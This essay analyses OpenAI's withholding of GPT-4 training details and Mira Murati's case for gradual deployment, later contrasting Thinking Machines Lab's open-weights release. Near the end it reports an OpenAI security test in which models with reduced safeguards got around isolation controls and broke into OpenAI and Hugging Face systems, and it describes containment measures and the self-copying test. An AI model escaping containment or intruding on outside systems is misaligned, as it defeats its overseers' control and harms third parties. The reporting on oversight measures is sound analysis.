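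OpenAI's rate has since gone up again. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for factual accuracy, but it guessed 59% of the time when it did not know the answer. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did so 55% of the time. These figures are not comparable with OpenAI's 2023 tests, which used different questions and scoring, but they bear on Murati's answer to Chang. Getting a general-purpose model to admit ignorance may well have been very difficult in 2023, but Google now has a model that guesses on only 4% of the questions it cannot answer. OpenAI's training choices are therefore a more likely explanation for a rate of 59% than difficulty alone.

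## Withheld details and gradual deployment

OpenAI published little that would help outsiders trace GPT-4's faults back to its training. In the technical report, the company wrote that the model was a Transformer (the standard design for language models) trained on public and licensed data, and then with RLHF. It gave no further details about the model's design and size, the hardware, the computing power used, the make-up of the data or the training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as its reasons.

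### What OpenAI kept back and why

OpenAI withheld numbers even where it was showing off a result. It had predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, using this formula:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computing power used in training, and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The constants a and b set how fast the loss falls as computing power grows, and c is the loss that no amount of computing power would remove. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after training began, and it proved accurate. But the company did not give the values of the constants, and its chart shows computing power only relative to GPT-4's, which is set to 1, so readers can't tell how much GPT-4 took.

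The secrecy about data also makes the exam results harder to verify, because a model may have memorized answers to questions that were in its training data. OpenAI looked for such questions and found that they made up a minority of the exam questions. It scored each exam with and without them and reported the lower score. It also found that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of tests, had accidentally got into the training data, so it left BIG-bench out of its results. These precautions were sensible, but nobody outside the company can repeat the check without the data.

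Ben Schmidt, a vice-president at the data-mapping firm Nomic AI, complained on launch day that OpenAI was "disclosing *nothing* about the contents of their training set". Silicon Republic (2023) quoted his tweet in an article about the wave of criticism that followed. "Nothing" is a slight exaggeration, since OpenAI said it had filtered out some sexual text and added part of a public set of school maths problems. But it did not name the websites it had used or the companies that had licensed data to it.

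Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was clearer than the technical report about which reason mattered more. He told Kahn that OpenAI kept the details secret mainly because "it is simply a competitive environment" and it did not want rivals to copy its work quickly. He said safety would become a reason later, once models could easily do serious harm. *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023) quotes a similar answer Sutskever gave The Verge, in which he called safety "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Sutskever also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research openly in the past.

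His ranking makes sense, because a rival could use the training method to build a competing model, whereas someone who wants help with a phishing email gains nothing from knowing GPT-4's size. The details could still be dangerous if they helped a careless developer catch up, but that danger also comes from competition. Mollman suggested copyright as another possible motive, because artists were already suing the makers of image generators over their training data. Sutskever did not reply when The Verge asked whether he could rule out pirated material in OpenAI's data, though that doesn't show the data contained any.

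OpenAI did publish the system card, including examples of the launch version's failures. It also released Evals, its software for testing models, so that others could write tests and inspect a model's answers one by one. It promised, without setting a date, to give further technical details to unnamed "additional third parties", who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

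### What Murati said about the secrecy

Murati came closest to addressing the withheld details in an April 2023 interview with the Associated Press, carried by SecurityWeek. She described GPT-4's rollout as slow and its availability as limited, and added that "it's certainly not open source". She offered this as a sign of care, but did not mention the missing details or say why they were withheld. She didn't do so that August either, when she talked at length about OpenAI's models with Martin Casado of the venture capital firm a16z. She may have explained the decision elsewhere, but no fuller public remark by her has surfaced, and there is no basis for attributing Sutskever's reasons to her.

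Her remark also concerns making the model open source, which means letting other people run and change it. That is a separate decision from leaving a description of the model out of the technical report. OpenAI could have published GPT-4's size and training method and still kept the model on its own servers.

There is a good safety argument for not releasing copies of GPT-4. OpenAI wrote in the system card that further training can change a model's behaviour but that the abilities from pre-training "remain latent". Anyone with a copy could therefore have tried to train the refusals away, and OpenAI could not have recalled the copies. But this argument does not justify withholding how much computing power OpenAI used to train the model.

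### The case for gradual deployment

Murati said much more about when to release models than about what to disclose. She did not set out the whole argument in one place, but her statements from March and April 2023 fit together as follows:

1. Developers cannot find all of a model's faults in a laboratory. They need "contact with reality", she told the Associated Press, to see where the weaknesses are.
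2. Public use shows where a model needs safeguards. Murati told ABC that ChatGPT was public mainly because "we're gathering a lot of feedback". The point about safeguards is a paraphrase of her in Good Morning America's story.
3. Society should start adapting to these models "before they become extremely powerful", as she put it in the conversation that Fast Company reported.
4. Developers should therefore release models early, and do it "in a way that's controlled and low risk", as she told the Associated Press.

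In a better-known version of the argument, Altman told ABC that it would be much worse to develop models in secret up to "GPT-7" and then drop that one "on the world all at once".

### Faults that a laboratory misses

The obvious objection to the first premise is that OpenAI had not finished testing GPT-4 in the laboratory. When the Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, it did not have the final version and could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for the task. OpenAI acknowledged that the center would need both before anyone could make "a reliable judgement" about such abilities. OpenAI could have arranged both before the launch.

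Murati told the Associated Press that before ChatGPT's release, business customers had used the underlying technology for months and a small, trusted group had tried the chat version. She said OpenAI knew the model's limitations well by then but had too little information from people. She told a16z that in the week before the launch, staff still worried that ChatGPT "wasn't good enough". Even after months of use by customers, they had misjudged their product, and they learned this only from the public release.

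That is decent evidence that developers predict public reactions badly. It is weaker evidence that they predict danger badly, since a company may fail to foresee what people will enjoy and still foresee what could hurt them. Bing's chatbot is more relevant to danger, and a limited trial in India had already exposed its hostility. This suggests that developers need real users to find such problems but may not need millions of them.

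### Learning from users

Feedback from the public was also worth money, as Kahn noted when Lowe told him that OpenAI had used it to refine GPT-4. Murati linked the two benefits when she told a16z that OpenAI had made "a strategic decision" to pursue a product because it did not think it could develop these systems without user feedback. A company that wanted only market share would also have released ChatGPT, so the release is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives.

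The premise can still be true if OpenAI had a commercial motive, provided the company used the feedback to fix faults. The system card gives an example. OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue and used them to train the reward model, the program that scores answers during RLHF. It also had GPT-4 list the made-up statements in its own answers and rewrite the answers without them, which produced pairs of worse and better answers for training the reward model. Both measures helped raise accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of popular falsehoods, to about 60%, from 30% for an earlier version. OpenAI did not separate the effect of the users' flags from that of the other changes.

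The order of events also favours Murati, because gradual deployment is supposed to involve learning from a weaker model before releasing a stronger one. GPT-4 already existed when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on the weaker GPT-3.5. Murati said in her a16z interview that OpenAI originally intended to have researchers try ChatGPT and to use their feedback to make GPT-4 safer and more reliable.

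Users can flag only the errors they notice, however, so the most convincing falsehoods are the least likely to be reported to OpenAI. People who deliberately misuse a model have no reason to report that it helped them. OpenAI used automated classifiers and human reviewers to look for misuse, but they could find only what they were built or trained to recognise.

### Time to adapt, and the race

At the summit in New York, Murati said that people would misuse the technology in "a ton of ways" and that some jobs would disappear. She added that society should not rely on the private sector alone to manage the risks. New York City's public schools had banned ChatGPT in early January, about five weeks after its release, to prevent cheating. Murati expected later versions to give pupils explanations suited to their background and way of learning. The ban supports her view that institutions start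 adapting once they can see a tool in use, though the schools had to adapt mid-year.

The most serious objection to this premise came from OpenAI's own research. The company worried that releasing GPT-4 would encourage a race in which developers lowered their safety standards and powerful AI arrived sooner. It called this "acceleration risk" and gave it as one reason for the six months of safety work. It then recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked how the launch's timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold the model would affect the race. They predicted that delaying the launch by another six months would reduce acceleration, and that quieter publicity than GPT-3 had received would too. The technical report credits four people with this work, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who later spoke publicly about the test in India.

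If the forecasters were right, an early release meant to give society more time to prepare can leave it with less. Suppose OpenAI releases a model six months sooner, and society gets six more months to get used to it. If the release also spurs rivals and brings extremely powerful models forward by eight months, society ends up with two months less to prepare. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish the size of the effect its forecasters expected. Murati's premise holds only if an early release gives society more time than it takes away by bringing powerful models forward.

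OpenAI called its forecasting "still experimental" and had learned from recent launches that quiet publicity has little effect when anyone can easily try a new ability. Google and Anthropic were also bringing out chatbots, so a delay at OpenAI might have achieved less than the forecasters hoped. None of this refutes the prediction about a longer delay, and OpenAI did not explain in the system card why it went ahead in March.

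OpenAI has since come closer to sharing the forecasters' concern. Its 2026 policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, called for "pacing the frontier" through collective action among the leading developers, backed by governments. In 2023, Murati had also wanted companies to coordinate, though not through the open letter.

Secrecy also makes adaptation harder. Researchers with access to GPT-4 could question it and record its answers, and Evals made that easier. They could not examine the training data to find out why an answer was biased or false. Altman and Murati wanted the public to learn about these models by using them, but people learn less from a system when only its owner can investigate why it behaves as it does.

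### Keeping the risk low

Murati's conclusion carries the condition that each release should be "controlled and low risk". A developer has to judge that risk before the release, largely from laboratory tests, but her argument starts from the claim that such tests miss things. If the tests are too weak to find a model's faults, it is hard to see how they can show that releasing it is safe.

The best reply is that a developer can leave many small faults for users to discover, so long as its tests have ruled out the catastrophic ones. The self-copying test was meant to help do this, so its limits are more troubling than an ordinary gap in testing. OpenAI could also correct or withdraw a model that ran on its own servers, so a mistake need not be permanent. Keeping GPT-4 closed therefore belongs in Murati's case, but hiding its technical details does not.

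A model's abilities can also grow after its release. OpenAI warned in the system card that fine-tuning, or prompting a model to reason step by step, could produce "capability jumps" in a model already in use. A release that seemed like a small step could therefore turn out to be a large one. The argument for gradual deployment becomes weaker as models improve, because it relies on learning from errors while they do little harm. As Murati worded it, the argument covers the period before models become "extremely powerful", and it gives developers little guidance after that.

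### Murati's later position on openness

Murati announced in September 2024 that she was leaving OpenAI, and she launched a company, Thinking Machines Lab, in February 2025. By 2026 she was making a case for openness that she had not made in her interviews about GPT-4. In a Bloomberg interview on 4 June, published in transcript as *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026), she said that involving more people in decisions about AI meant sharing knowledge and tools, and that this was part of the reason for "a more open approach with our lab". She wanted people to judge a system for themselves instead of relying on an authority's "stamp of approval". In April 2023 she had offered the public mostly OpenAI's assurance that it had been careful.

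Six weeks later the lab released Inkling, its first open-weights model. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and train it further. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives the kind of detail that OpenAI withheld for GPT-4. The model has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion at a time. The lab trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. 箫雨's *OpenAI前女CTO创业发布首款AI模型* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the lab based the design on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and used data generated by another Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, in the later stages of training.

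The comparison is slightly too favorable to Murati, because openness suited Thinking Machines Lab as a newcomer in 2026 much as secrecy had suited OpenAI as the leader in 2023. The lab wrote that Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", so it had less to lose by describing it than OpenAI did with GPT-4. The lab also sells Tinker, a service customers use to adapt models, and a model they can adapt freely helps that business.

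*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, an unsigned statement Thinking Machines Lab published on 31 July 2026, acknowledges that releasing weights is irreversible and that criminals can use them too. It proposes widening access in stages, for example by starting with a monitored service on the lab's own computers, and choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each stage. This is Murati's case for gradual deployment, with open weights as a possible last stage. It also fits her 2023 remark, since the lab could keep a leading model closed and release a weaker one.

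Before releasing Inkling, the lab gave four outside organisations early access. It also fine-tuned the model to bring out its most harmful abilities, a kind of test the Alignment Research Center could not run on GPT-4. The lab concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The weakness of this standard is that if every developer compares its model with those already public, each can add a little risk and still pass, so the total keeps rising. The lab called such a finding "important but not sufficient" and said it had also considered whether Inkling made harmful abilities easier to use. According to 箫雨, it was still working on the safeguards for open weights when it released the model.

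### OpenAI's controls before release

OpenAI's models can now pose a risk to outside systems before they are released. In its 2026 policy paper on cyber defence, the company described an internal security test in which models running with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident began inside the laboratory, which Murati had treated in 2023 as too sheltered to reveal a model's faults.

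OpenAI has responded by moving its checks earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to document the safety of a leading model before they continue certain kinds of training. OpenAI wants this documentation to become a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but it called that goal aspirational.

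OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI keeps a model in an isolated environment during research, tests its alignment and monitors it closely while staff use it, and guards against misuse and misalignment once it is public. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has got online. Staff can also stop a research job, and the model's output must then end within 35 seconds.
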